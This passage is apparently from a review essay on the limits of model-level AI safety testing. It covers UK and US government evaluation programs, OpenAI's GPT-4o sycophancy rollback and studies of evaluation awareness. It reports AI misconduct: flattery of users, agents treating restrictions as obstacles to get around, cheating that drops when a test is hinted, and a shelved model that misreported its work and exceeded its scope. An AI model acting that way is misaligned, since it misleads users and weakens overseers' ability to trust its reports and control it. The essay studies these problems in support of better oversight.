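Evidence of a technology's effects on society also tends to come late, when the technology is harder to change. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem was the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads.

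Software updates only partly ease the dilemma, because they change the model but not the society around it. If companies stop training junior staff, they may have too few experienced employees ten years later, and a new version of the model will not supply them. Schools, workplaces and laws will also have adapted to the technology by then.

Pre-release tests of a model take place when it is still easy to change course, but they provide little information about its effects on society. Studies of society provide that information later, when a company or government can do less with it. Both approaches therefore have a timing problem, and asking developers to assess long-term effects before release does not solve it, because the evidence does not exist yet.

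Collingridge recommended relying less on prediction and preferring technologies whose mistakes people can discover quickly and correct easily. For AI, this might mean releasing a model to a small group first, agreeing in advance which signs of harm to monitor, and keeping a way to withdraw the model. Developers who let anyone download a model give up the ability to withdraw it.

### When every model behaves well

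AI safety researchers Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues go further than most of the critics in their argument about society. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), they argue that humanity could permanently lose control over its future even if no AI system seized power or disobeyed its operator.

They argue that institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because institutions need people. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. This need gives people bargaining power. For example, workers can strike, and a government that depends on income tax has a reason to keep its citizens employed.

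If AI could do most of this work better and more cheaply, competition would push organizations to use it. A company that kept its human staff might lose customers to one that did not, and a country might fear falling behind its rivals. As institutions needed people less, they would have less reason to serve them. These changes could also reinforce one another. For instance, companies that earned large profits from AI could use the money to weaken laws that protect workers.

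Every model in this account could follow its operator's instructions, refuse to help with weapons, tell the truth and pass its safety tests. The harm would come from many separate decisions to replace people with AI, each of which could be sensible for whoever made it. In this respect, the argument supports the critics' claim that safety is not a property of a model alone.

One objection is that the argument assumes a narrow kind of alignment. A model that cared about humanity as a whole, and not just its operator's wishes, might warn people about the process or help them organize against it. People would also keep their votes and property for some time, and could use them to tax AI companies or reserve certain decisions for humans. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition and AI's growing influence on politics and culture to weaken these defenses, but nobody knows how quickly that would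 happen or whether governments would respond in time. Their paper relies on reasoning and historical comparisons rather than measurements of something that has already happened.

Model-level tests are still relevant to part of that chain. Institutions can stop depending on people only if AI can do nearly all of the work they now need people for. As long as tests show that models cannot do some important kinds of that work, the most extreme version of the outcome is unlikely. Once models can do the work, further tests of their abilities reveal little about whether institutions will keep serving people.

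Kulveit and colleagues therefore recommend tracking society directly, for example by measuring how much economic activity depends on AI instead of human labor. These measures would also face the attribution problem, since workers' share of income can fall for many reasons. But a government could respond to such a fall by changing taxes or supporting workers without first proving that AI caused it. It would need much stronger evidence of the cause to justify restricting a particular model.

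## How government institutes and independent evaluators responded

The British government launched the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November 2023 with a scope well beyond dangerous abilities. The government's announcement, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, listed risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI. This broad scope was probably not a response to DeepMind's sociotechnical paper, which had appeared only weeks earlier.

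Government institutes and independent evaluators have seldom answered the critics directly. Most of those that began to study users and society did so for their own reasons. The clearest reply to the critics appeared in a British call for grant applications.

### Britain's first plan and its grants

The AI Safety Institute's first evaluation plan, from February 2024, named societal impacts as one of four areas of work, alongside misuse, autonomous systems and safeguards. Christopher Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist at Oxford, would lead research on what people use AI for and how it affects them. The plan also listed uplift studies among the institute's methods.

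The early results still came mainly from testing models alone. In one test, the institute gave a language model descriptions of teenagers and asked it to recommend careers. For a teenager who liked French and history, the model recommended becoming a diplomat 93 percent of the time if the parents were affluent and 13 percent of the time if they were less affluent. In the less affluent case, it usually suggested becoming a historian. The institute chose career advice because bias in it could plausibly affect someone's earnings. However, no teenagers took part, so the test could not show whether anyone would follow the advice.

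A study of cyberattacks had a similar limit. Experts from the security company Trail of Bits divided an attack into tasks and compared models' performance with that of experts. They concluded that models might help novices with a few of the tasks, but they had no data on how novices performed without a model. The institute acknowledged this and warned that models were wrong often enough to possibly make some novices worse at a task.

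In May 2024 the AI Safety Institute went further and announced funding for research on the systems and infrastructure in which models operate. Its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* (2024) stated that the institute had so far focused on how models themselves could be misused or cause accidental harm. It added that the risks also depend on those systems and infrastructure, which is essentially the critics' argument.

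Of the government documents discussed here, the AI Security Institute's *Advancing the field of systemic AI safety*, which opened the program to applicants later that year, comes closest to a direct reply to the critics. It cites Weidinger and colleagues' 2023 paper and Dobbe's lessons from system safety in its footnotes, and calls for a "more holistic approach to system safety".

The institute responded by keeping its dangerous-capability evaluations, which would show whether a model could support a cyberattack, and adding grants for research on how vulnerable critical infrastructure is and how to protect it. In the formula for added attacks given earlier, the evaluations estimate s, the chance that a model supplies a missing step, and the grant-funded research is meant to reduce d, the chance that defenses fail.

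### A new name and a different scope

On February 14, 2025, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* stated that the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". It would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and a new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office.

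Kyle said the institute's work would not change, and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. In a statement to Parliament, the UK government said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. This account of the team's priorities is hard to reconcile with the launch announcement, which named bias as a risk to explore, or with the first plan, which presented the career-advice test as a case study.

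Kyle also wrote to the chair of a parliamentary committee that others were dealing with bias and free speech (UK government, 2025). But Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI, said it was unclear whether the government still had a plan for the harms it had dropped (The Independent, *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*).

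After the renaming, the institute still planned work beyond testing models alone. AISI's research agenda, published under the new name, lists six areas of risk, including Societal Resilience, which was new for 2025. Researchers in that area planned to use interviews, case studies, field observations and data to track how people and businesses use AI. They also wanted to model risks such as overreliance, job losses and unstable markets in which many AI agents trade with one another.

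Another area, Human Influence, relies mainly on laboratory studies with human participants, including the institute's persuasion experiments. The team also studies the one-sided emotional bonds people can form with chatbots. Even the cybersecurity team planned to compare less skilled people who had AI models with others who had only the internet, a comparison missing from the 2023 study.

The institute's agenda also draws on Leveson's ideas. The institute uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding hazards that builds on Leveson's STAMP, to map how people might lose control of autonomous AI. It then uses this system-safety analysis to choose and design model-level tests for the abilities that would let a model defeat particular controls.

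The AI Security Institute's *Navigating the uncharted*, which introduces the Societal Resilience team, argues that the greatest risks from new technologies rarely come from the technology itself but from how people deploy and adopt it. The team started with four problems:

- overreliance on AI in critical services such as energy grids
- emotional dependence on AI companions
- fraud and other crime
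- instability in financial markets

It chose potentially serious harms that it thought it could track and reduce. This approach is sensible for a small team but favors harms that are easy to measure.

Between 2023 and 2025, the institute dropped one kind of harm and adopted more ways of studying the others. A system safety engineer would welcome the research on how people use AI. An ethics researcher who cares most about discrimination would see that the institute no longer studied it, despite adopting the recommended methods. A minister set the terms on which the institute defined AI safety, which is the issue Lazar and Nelson had raised.

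Much of the agenda still describes tests of models. The institute had built more than 80 automated cybersecurity evaluations. Its criminal-misuse test sent a model questions about crimes and used another model to grade whether the answers gave substantial help. The institute noted that this test measured only willingness to comply in single text exchanges, and it planned to add trials with people.

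### METR on the price of a trial

Independent evaluators turned to human trials because the results of their existing tests no longer reassured them. In February 2026, METR published a post by a researcher who had helped run Active Site's laboratory trial, in which language models did not significantly improve novices' success at the core tasks. The post's conclusions are the researcher's own, not an official METR position.

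Companies could once argue that a model was safe because it knew less biology than experts did. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 percent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, so that argument no longer worked. But a high score did not prove that a novice could use the model in a laboratory.

The post argues that the trial was worth the effort. Its surprising result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. The trial also measured how well novices do without AI, which people had disagreed about. Future trials can use that measurement to judge whether newer models help more.

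Speed is a greater problem because companies usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new leading models came out during this trial's eight weeks. The researcher therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year, to check whether the quick tests that companies run on every model still measure what people think they measure.

Under this proposal, some models would be in use for months before anyone ran a trial. According to the post, this is acceptable only if the company can reverse its decision, for example by tightening the safeguards on a model it runs itself. The proposal does not work for a model that people have already downloaded, or when even a few months of misuse could be catastrophic.

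The trial cost $1.9 million. By the post's estimates, one well-known set of virology questions cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench, a larger set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Question sets cost less per result because researchers can reuse them on every new model, but models now beat many benchmarks within months. According to the post, skilled staff are a tighter limit than money, because the trial took four people more than a year of dedicated work.

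It also argues that most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants another model adds little to the total. But if everyone in a group can use every model, the trial measures only their combined effect. Comparing models requires more groups and more participants.

Detecting modest effects also takes more people. Suppose 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, as in the Active Site trial. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling of that rate, researchers would need about 320 people per group, roughly four times as many as Active Site had. A trial of Active Site's size would have about a three in four chance of detecting a rise of 15 percentage points, the post's example of a larger effect.

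Trials can also underestimate what a model makes possible. Forty percent of the participants never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped the model identify what had gone wrong. People outside the laboratory may spend months learning to use a model or building tools around it. The researcher therefore describes trials as perhaps the "first among equals" of the sources of evidence, and wants companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed.

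Trials with experts would be harder still, partly because researchers would have to decide what counts as success on a problem nobody has solved. The post recommends starting pilots now.

### Bringing the two communities together

Other researchers met to try to bring AI safety and AI ethics closer together. A Stanford workshop on November 16 and 17, 2023, where Lazar gave the opening remarks, included people from both fields, among them staff from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Valenzuela and Harding report that Shazeda Ahmed of UCLA began by describing AI safety as a close-knit community with its own forums, vocabulary and funders, which had helped the field grow quickly but risked excluding outsiders.

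Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT used a result from technical AI safety to argue for including people whose interests designers might otherwise omit. He and Simon Zhuang had shown that, under certain assumptions, a machine pursuing only some of the things a person cares about will eventually make that person arbitrarily worse off, because it takes resources from the things its goal leaves out. The same mathematics applies if each thing matters to a different person, so the people whose interests are omitted would be harmed as well as missing the benefits. Some of the audience doubted how well this describes real systems, since the proof assumes that the things people care about are independent of one another.

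The company researchers presented ways to give the public more influence over models. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic described a project in which about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a model to follow. The resulting model performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's own principles and showed slightly less bias. Nahema Marchal and Iason Gabriel of Google DeepMind had used focus groups from marginalized communities for a similar purpose. Neither project examined what happens when people use the models. Participants also questioned whether a company should run such a process.

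The workshop also covered the practical limits of the critics' methods. Shalaleh Rismani of the Mila research institute recommended STPA, but the discussion showed that it requires analysts to have some control over the system and to know which losses they want to prevent. Both are difficult with a chatbot that people can ask almost anything. When someone asked how evaluations could have real consequences, Irene Solaiman said it depends on the subject, and a finding that a model might promote terrorism would probably have more effect than most.

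The Stanford McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Toward a More Expansive Perspective on AI Safety* reports that Lazar and other participants were planning further events. The workshop produced no joint test or standard, and its main conclusion was that more kinds of people should work on the problem.

*Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* (Curtis, Iyer and colleagues, 2025) grew out of a separate set of conversations, mostly at a Berkeley workshop in 2023, and contains 15 proposals. Its 14 authors came from universities and nonprofits, including the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks, and the AI & Democracy Foundation. None listed an affiliation with OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

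Seven proposals concern governance, such as legal liability and support for whistleblowers. Five concern understanding AI systems, and three concern effects on society, such as political polarization. Curtis and colleagues left out ideas that had little support or no contributor to develop them. They also left out ideas that did not involve new research, such as creating public institutions. The agenda therefore covers the two communities' agreements more fully than their disagreements.

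Curtis and colleagues propose investigating AI accidents in their social context, using Leveson's STAMP as a starting point. They recommend setting up monitoring in advance, because investigators often cannot reconstruct an accident without the right records. They also suggest adding templates for such investigations to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm.

Another proposal, from Curtis and colleagues, concerns interpretability, the technical branch of safety research that tries to explain what happens inside a model. They want researchers to check whether these explanations help users, for example by testing whether someone who has read an explanation can predict what the model will do next.

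The British institute cited a 2024 version of the agenda in its call for grant applications. Samuel Curtis, who co-wrote the agenda, later joined the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American government's AI testing body.

### Field tests in the United States

That center is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had adopted sociotechnical language before the DeepMind paper appeared. Data & Society's *Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* quotes a NIST framework from January 2023 that calls AI systems "inherently socio-technical in nature".

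In May 2024, NIST launched Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), a program it described as a way to advance sociotechnical testing. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) set out three levels of testing: model tests with a fixed list of prompts, red teaming, and field tests of what happens when ordinary people use an application. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Policy Needs a Sociotechnical Perspective*, by a Data & Society researcher, called ARIA one of the most notable government efforts to reflect a sociotechnical approach.

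*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, to which five organizations submitted seven applications. The three tasks were mild substitutes for more serious risks. Discussing a television series without revealing the plot stood in for guarding private or dangerous information. Meal planning represented harms from personalization, including bias, and travel planning represented confident false statements.

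The table shows three example results. Scores run from 0 to 10, and a higher score means more risk.

| Application and task | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, travel planning | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 |
| B, television series | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 |
| C, meal planning | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 |

Within each application, risk scores clearly differed across the three levels of testing, though NIST (2025) warns against comparing one application with another. Application A looked over three times as risky in the field test as in the model test, while application C looked less than half as risky. Someone with only the model-level score would have underestimated A's risk and overestimated C's.

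The prompts may explain part of the difference. The model tests used only three to eight prompts per task, and some of the meal-planning prompts were deliberately awkward, such as a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", which few people planning a real meal would make. The overall score in each example is the highest of the three scores, so a good result with real users cannot offset a bad one in the model test.

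The pilot was also much smaller than the program NIST had envisaged. A 2024 NIST overview suggested that field testing might involve several thousand people. In the pilot, annotators examined 508 conversations across all three levels. In the first round, they assessed 741 times whether an application had broken its rules, and in 111 of those cases they could not tell.

Mark Przybocki of NIST told GovCIO Media & Research, in *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, that a single number is often not enough to describe how an AI system performs. The ARIA program is continuing, and in September 2026 NIST published a manual for planning similar evaluations. ARIA does not certify products or require companies to run a field test before releasing a model.

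In 2024, academics and civil society leaders met with the US AI Safety Institute, which was also part of NIST. They asked it to include sociotechnical perspectives and social scientists in model evaluation and to be clearer about its goals, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *US AI Safety Institute Listening Session with Academic and Civil Society Leaders* (2024). Some people from these groups also joined the institute, including Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist who teaches technology ethics. He describes his year there in *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*.

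The institute also ran a consortium of outside organizations. *Troubling translation* (Oduro, Marwick and colleagues, 2025) used it as one of two case studies of how social research reaches policymakers. The study found that influence depended on building relationships with officials, and that "translating" findings into simpler language, as researchers are often told to do, was not enough. It recommends existing routes into government that many academics may not know about. Three of its four authors work at Data & Society, which promotes the sociotechnical approach, so they also face the problem they studied.

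### How much has moved beyond the model

By 2026, the critics' diagnosis had become widely accepted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, prepared by more than 100 experts and backed by over 30 countries and international organizations, describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world performance. Bengio and colleagues conclude that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict behavior in use. To understand the risk, evaluators have to examine real deployments, including how different users interact with a system and what happens as a result.

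Bengio and colleagues cite a study of more than 300,000 real interactions in a medical setting, where models with strong benchmark scores still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers. They also argue that tests before release can't anticipate every failure because people use AI in so many ways. They describe research on measuring real-world effects as immature and fragmented, so evaluators who accepted the critique still had no ready method for measuring those effects.

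Spending has been modest where figures exist. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* put the systemic safety fund's total at £8.5 million, including £4 million for a first phase. Cummings (2026) reports in *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* that 20 projects received up to £200,000 each and that the institute plans larger awards.

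That same month, the institute announced £27 million for 60 alignment projects, almost seven times as much (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*). The comparison overstates the difference in the government's own priorities because companies and other governments also contributed to the alignment fund. OpenAI alone committed about £5.6 million.

The British institute had about two dozen researchers in February 2024, but there appear to be no public figures for how many of its staff now study users or society. Its account of the Societal Resilience team gives no headcount or budget, and NIST's report on the ARIA pilot does not give the program's cost.

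There also seems to be no count, like DeepMind's, of how the institutes' own evaluations divide among the three layers. Some of their published studies with people are large, such as the persuasion experiments, but participant numbers are little help in judging how much effort went into model tests, many of which the institutes keep confidential.

The size of the British grants limits what their recipients can do. Active Site's trial cost about £1.4 million. The first phase of the systemic fund would have paid for fewer than three such trials, and the largest individual grant would have covered about a seventh of one.

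## How AI companies responded

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, days after releasing it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them whether or not they were right. Most of the company's tests had found nothing wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the tests missed the problem and what the company planned to change.

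### What the tests of GPT-4o missed

OpenAI reviewed the update in four ways. It used question sets to measure skills such as mathematics and coding, along with personality and general usefulness. Internal experts talked to the model. Safety tests mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, but also included answers about suicide and health. Finally, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of customers in an A/B test and compared their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences and patterns of use with those for the old version.

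OpenAI's update generally did well on the question sets, and customers in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the experts said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone than about sycophancy. No release test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. The company gave the customers' reactions more weight than the experts' doubts and launched the update, a decision it later called wrong.

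Users soon noticed the model's sycophancy. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) described uncritical praise for virtually any idea and even support for delusions. According to OpenAI, the model also fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. Late on Sunday, April 27, the company reduced the problem without retraining by changing ChatGPT's standing instructions to the model. It began restoring the old version the next day.

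The update combined several changes, including better use of customer feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, a kind of failure that would be familiar to a system safety engineer. One change rewarded the model during training for responses that users gave a thumbs-up. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so this probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

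The episode gives less support to critics who want more tests with real people, because the A/B test was one. It misled OpenAI because it measured whether customers liked the answers, and people often like flattery. In its first statement, which Willison (2025) quoted on a blog, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A model-level test, such as checking whether the model praised a hopeless business plan, could have caught at least some of the problem. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process.

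A small trial can also miss rare harms. Suppose one user in 20,000 has a conversation that leads to serious harm. Among 500 million users, that would be 25,000 people, but a trial with 10,000 customers would have about a 60 percent chance of including none of them.

OpenAI also committed to treating deception, hallucination (making things up), unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and customers were happy. Its tests of deception and hallucination had previously been used mostly to track progress and had not directly blocked launches. The company planned to let volunteers try some models early and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

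OpenAI also acknowledged that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Its tests had stayed much the same even though the deployment context had changed.

### Agents that did worse in tests

With GPT-4o, good test results came before bad behavior in use. OpenAI later found the opposite pattern in agents. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in production, the industry's word for real use. The tests were long tasks during which an agent encountered something relevant to safety, such as a warning, a restriction or an obstacle, and had to decide how to respond. The researchers matched these tests with production decisions that turned on a comparable distinction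 and calculated:

gap = success rate in tests − success rate in comparable production decisions

With all six models, the agents made the right decision less often in tests than in real work, and for some the difference was substantial.

Critics would expect models to do worse in real use than in tests. They usually complain that a clean test leaves out the complications of real use and so makes a model look safer than it is. Many safety researchers similarly worry that a model will behave well because it recognizes a test, then behave worse after deployment. Either way, a developer would be too confident. If, in a hypothetical case, an agent instead succeeded in 80 percent of test decisions and 95 percent of real ones, the test would make its failure rate look four times as high as it is.

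Hsu and Arnesen propose an explanation based on how a model interprets the test's purpose. Telling agents that they were in an evaluation did not significantly change their success rates, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what it measured shifted those rates substantially in opposite directions. The gaps were also largest in the models that most often stated the wrong objective.

For example, suppose an agent has to repair a program and finds a notice forbidding changes to one file. In an ordinary job, it might stop and ask. If it assumes the task is a test of coding skill, it may treat the notice as an obstacle to get around, and fail because the test actually measures whether it respects restrictions.

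The result supports the critics' general point that test scores don't carry over directly to real use, but it contradicts the assumption that the error always favors the developer. OpenAI cannot correct the error by adding a few points to each score, because it depends on what each model guesses about each test. A model that guesses correctly might do better in tests than in use.

The comparison also depends on which production decisions count as comparable. If one production decision in 1,000 is dangerous and an agent gets half of those wrong, its overall success rate falls by only 0.05 percentage points. An agent could therefore do well on average in production and still handle the dangerous cases badly.

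*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes an informal experiment in which a hint about testing reduced cheating by one of Anthropic's models. On a task with a tempting way to cheat, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence describing the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57 to 53 percent. OpenAI found that merely mentioning an evaluation changes little, but the sentence in this experiment also hinted at what the benchmark measured, which may explain the difference. The experiment took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task, so the result is only suggestive.

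Anthropic reports how often its models take testing into account. Its researchers use tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge then scores each transcript from an automated audit. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 36 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers do not know whether to trust the model more or less than its audit suggests.

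### Bringing real use into the tests

Companies knew before most of these incidents that their tests were weak. In October 2023, the same month as DeepMind's sociotechnical paper, Anthropic's *Challenges in evaluating AI systems* warned that many existing evaluations were limited indicators of capability or safety. Since then, companies have gained far more records of people using their products, and OpenAI has begun to build tests from them.

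OpenAI's Deployment Simulation method replays recent conversations using a new model before its release to estimate how often the model would misbehave. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* reports that models identified these replays as tests about as rarely as they identified real use as a test, unlike in traditional evaluations. For kinds of misbehavior whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, the paper found that the method's estimates were more accurate than a baseline from previous production data in eight of eleven cases, and more accurate than a baseline from deliberately challenging prompts in four of four.

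With so few comparisons, a method no better than the production baseline would win at least eight of eleven about one time in nine. Replay also has a built-in limit, because the users in the recorded conversations were responding to an older model. It can show that a new model flatters people more, but not whether they come back the next day because of it.

OpenAI also turns failures in use into tests. After a long-running model caused incidents inside the company, OpenAI paused its internal use and wrote new adversarial evaluations based on them. Improving the model's results on these evaluations led to safer behavior when staff used it again. This approach resembles a 2025 proposal by Weidinger, Raji and colleagues that evaluators use evidence from deployment to correct earlier tests. OpenAI also began to monitor whole sequences of actions to assess what outcome they were leading to. That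 partly addresses Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that an attacker can divide a harmful project into harmless steps, at least when all the steps pass through one company's system.

Few outsiders can check this work. OpenAI acknowledges that evidence from real use is often the most informative, and that companies usually cannot share it because users' conversations are private. Academics can run published benchmarks but cannot repeat tests that use recent ChatGPT conversations. As companies get better at testing with real data, the public has to rely more on the companies' own reports.

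In November 2026, OpenAI began a pilot that partly addresses the sociotechnical critique. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes how Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. They assess safeguards and monitoring systems as well as models, under rules that cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. All four organizations are known mainly for technical research. A similar arrangement for psychologists or economists would come closer to what the critics want.

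OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) shows that the company's methods have expanded beyond fixed tests to include monitoring during training and internal use, simulated deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators search for bad behavior. It still lists fixed tests first, for measuring risks the company already knows about.

### One model behind two sets of safeguards

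Anthropic's recent releases show most clearly how much a company can change a model's risk without changing its capabilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April 2026 but let only a handful of organizations use it, because the company considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company released a public model of the same class, Fable 5, less than three months later. Fable 5 was more capable than anything Anthropic had released before, but the company had added safeguards to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology.

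According to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable and Mythos share a base model. Anthropic released Fable for general use with cautious safeguards and gave a small group of partners Mythos without the restrictions in areas such as cybersecurity. It kept this arrangement when it released version 5.2 of both models in November 2026. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, but organizations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos 5.2.

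A capability test of the model underlying Fable and Mythos would give one result for both products, although their risks differ. In the formula for added attacks, Fable's safeguards are meant to reduce s, the chance that the model supplies a missing step. Restricting Mythos to approved organizations is meant to reduce N, the number of attempts. How well the restriction works depends on how carefully Anthropic checks applicants and whether approved organizations protect their accounts.

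The safeguards also burden honest users, as Narayanan and Kapoor would predict. Fable may refuse a biologist's question about an ordinary experiment. After releasing Fable 5, Anthropic updated the model's biology safeguards, which substantially reduced such false positives, according to the company's *Claude Fable 5.2* page.

OpenAI also varies protections by user. According to its safety overview, OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from people flagged by OpenAI as potentially high-risk, including requests on subjects with both harmless and harmful uses. Flagging users supplies some of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said a model lacks, though an attacker with a new account may have no history to flag.

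Model-level tests are still necessary. Anthropic could decide that Fable needed protections in cybersecurity and biology only because it knew what the underlying model could do. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* lists testing as one layer alongside usage policies, training, real-time enforcement and the search for new kinds of misuse.

### A release that OpenAI canceled

Model tests can still stop a release. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product Codex in October. According to Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users about its work. The Wall Street Journal had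 reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, including by not accurately disclosing what it had done in some cases. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, adds that the model was willing to go beyond a request without asking for further directions.

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on sale even though the model had reached the company's highest threshold for a dangerous ability. It had responded to the model's abilities in stages. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities and was pausing internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company added protections once it could not rule out the ability, without waiting for proof that Astra had it.

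Such protections are harder to build against bad conduct by the model itself. A company can block requests for help with hacking because most customers never make them. But an agent may exceed its instructions on any task, and users often rely on the agent's own report to learn whether it did. If that report is unreliable, they may not find out.

The decision also fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o rollback to let problems such as deception block a launch. Kroll and colleagues had complained about safety reviews that could not stop a release, and this one stopped a major product. OpenAI nevertheless set the standard, ran the tests and judged the result itself, and outsiders could not tell how far short the model fell. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) notes that the reports gave no new release date and that the company had not said whether the model could ever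 meet its requirements.

Hsu and Arnesen's findings, published five weeks later, make such a decision harder to interpret. If GPT-6.1 misunderstood the purpose of its tests, it may have behaved worse in them than it would have with customers. There is no public evidence that this happened, and canceling a release because of a false alarm does much less damage than releasing an agent that misleads people about its work. But a company that wants to keep basing release decisions on such tests has both commercial and safety reasons to make them more realistic.

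### Persuasion in company frameworks and the EU code

AI companies' policies differ on whether persuasion counts as a severe risk. OpenAI tracked it in its first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, alongside cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy. When OpenAI tested GPT-4o in 2024, partly by measuring changes in people's political opinions, persuasion was the only one of the four areas it rated above "low". OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, shortly before the sycophantic update. It said it would address the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse.

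In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm.

OpenAI's rules about campaigning deal with how people use a model, which is where critics of model-level testing think most protection against misuse belongs. Unlike a threshold, however, the rules do not commit OpenAI to any particular response if a new model turns out to be far more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments suggest that models would already have crossed a threshold based only on beating human persuaders, while the eight-week study of covert persuasion found little effect in ordinary use. DeepMind's wording also requires evaluators to consider the setting and the severity of the harm, so a persuasion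 score alone could not determine whether a model had reached the threshold.

The European Union has taken DeepMind's side on this point. Its Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, published in July 2025, names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most advanced models should always assess. The others are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; cyberattacks; and loss of control. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

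The code adopts much of the critics' argument. Developers have to consider a model's abilities and tendencies, along with factors such as its access to tools, how many people use it, how closely humans supervise it and how it interacts with other AI systems. Testers should give the model tools and prompts that match its expected use, and the developer has to keep gathering evidence after release. The code is less demanding about uplift. It lists human uplift studies as one possible method, so developers can choose other kinds of test instead. Many will probably do so, given what Active Site's laboratory trial cost.

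### What companies disclose

Better testing would inform public debate better if companies published the results. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues worked with the EvalEval coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, on a 2025 study of 186 reports that developers had issued with new models and 183 post-release evaluations. They found that the developers' reporting on social impacts was sparse and often superficial, and that reporting on bias and environmental impact had declined over time.

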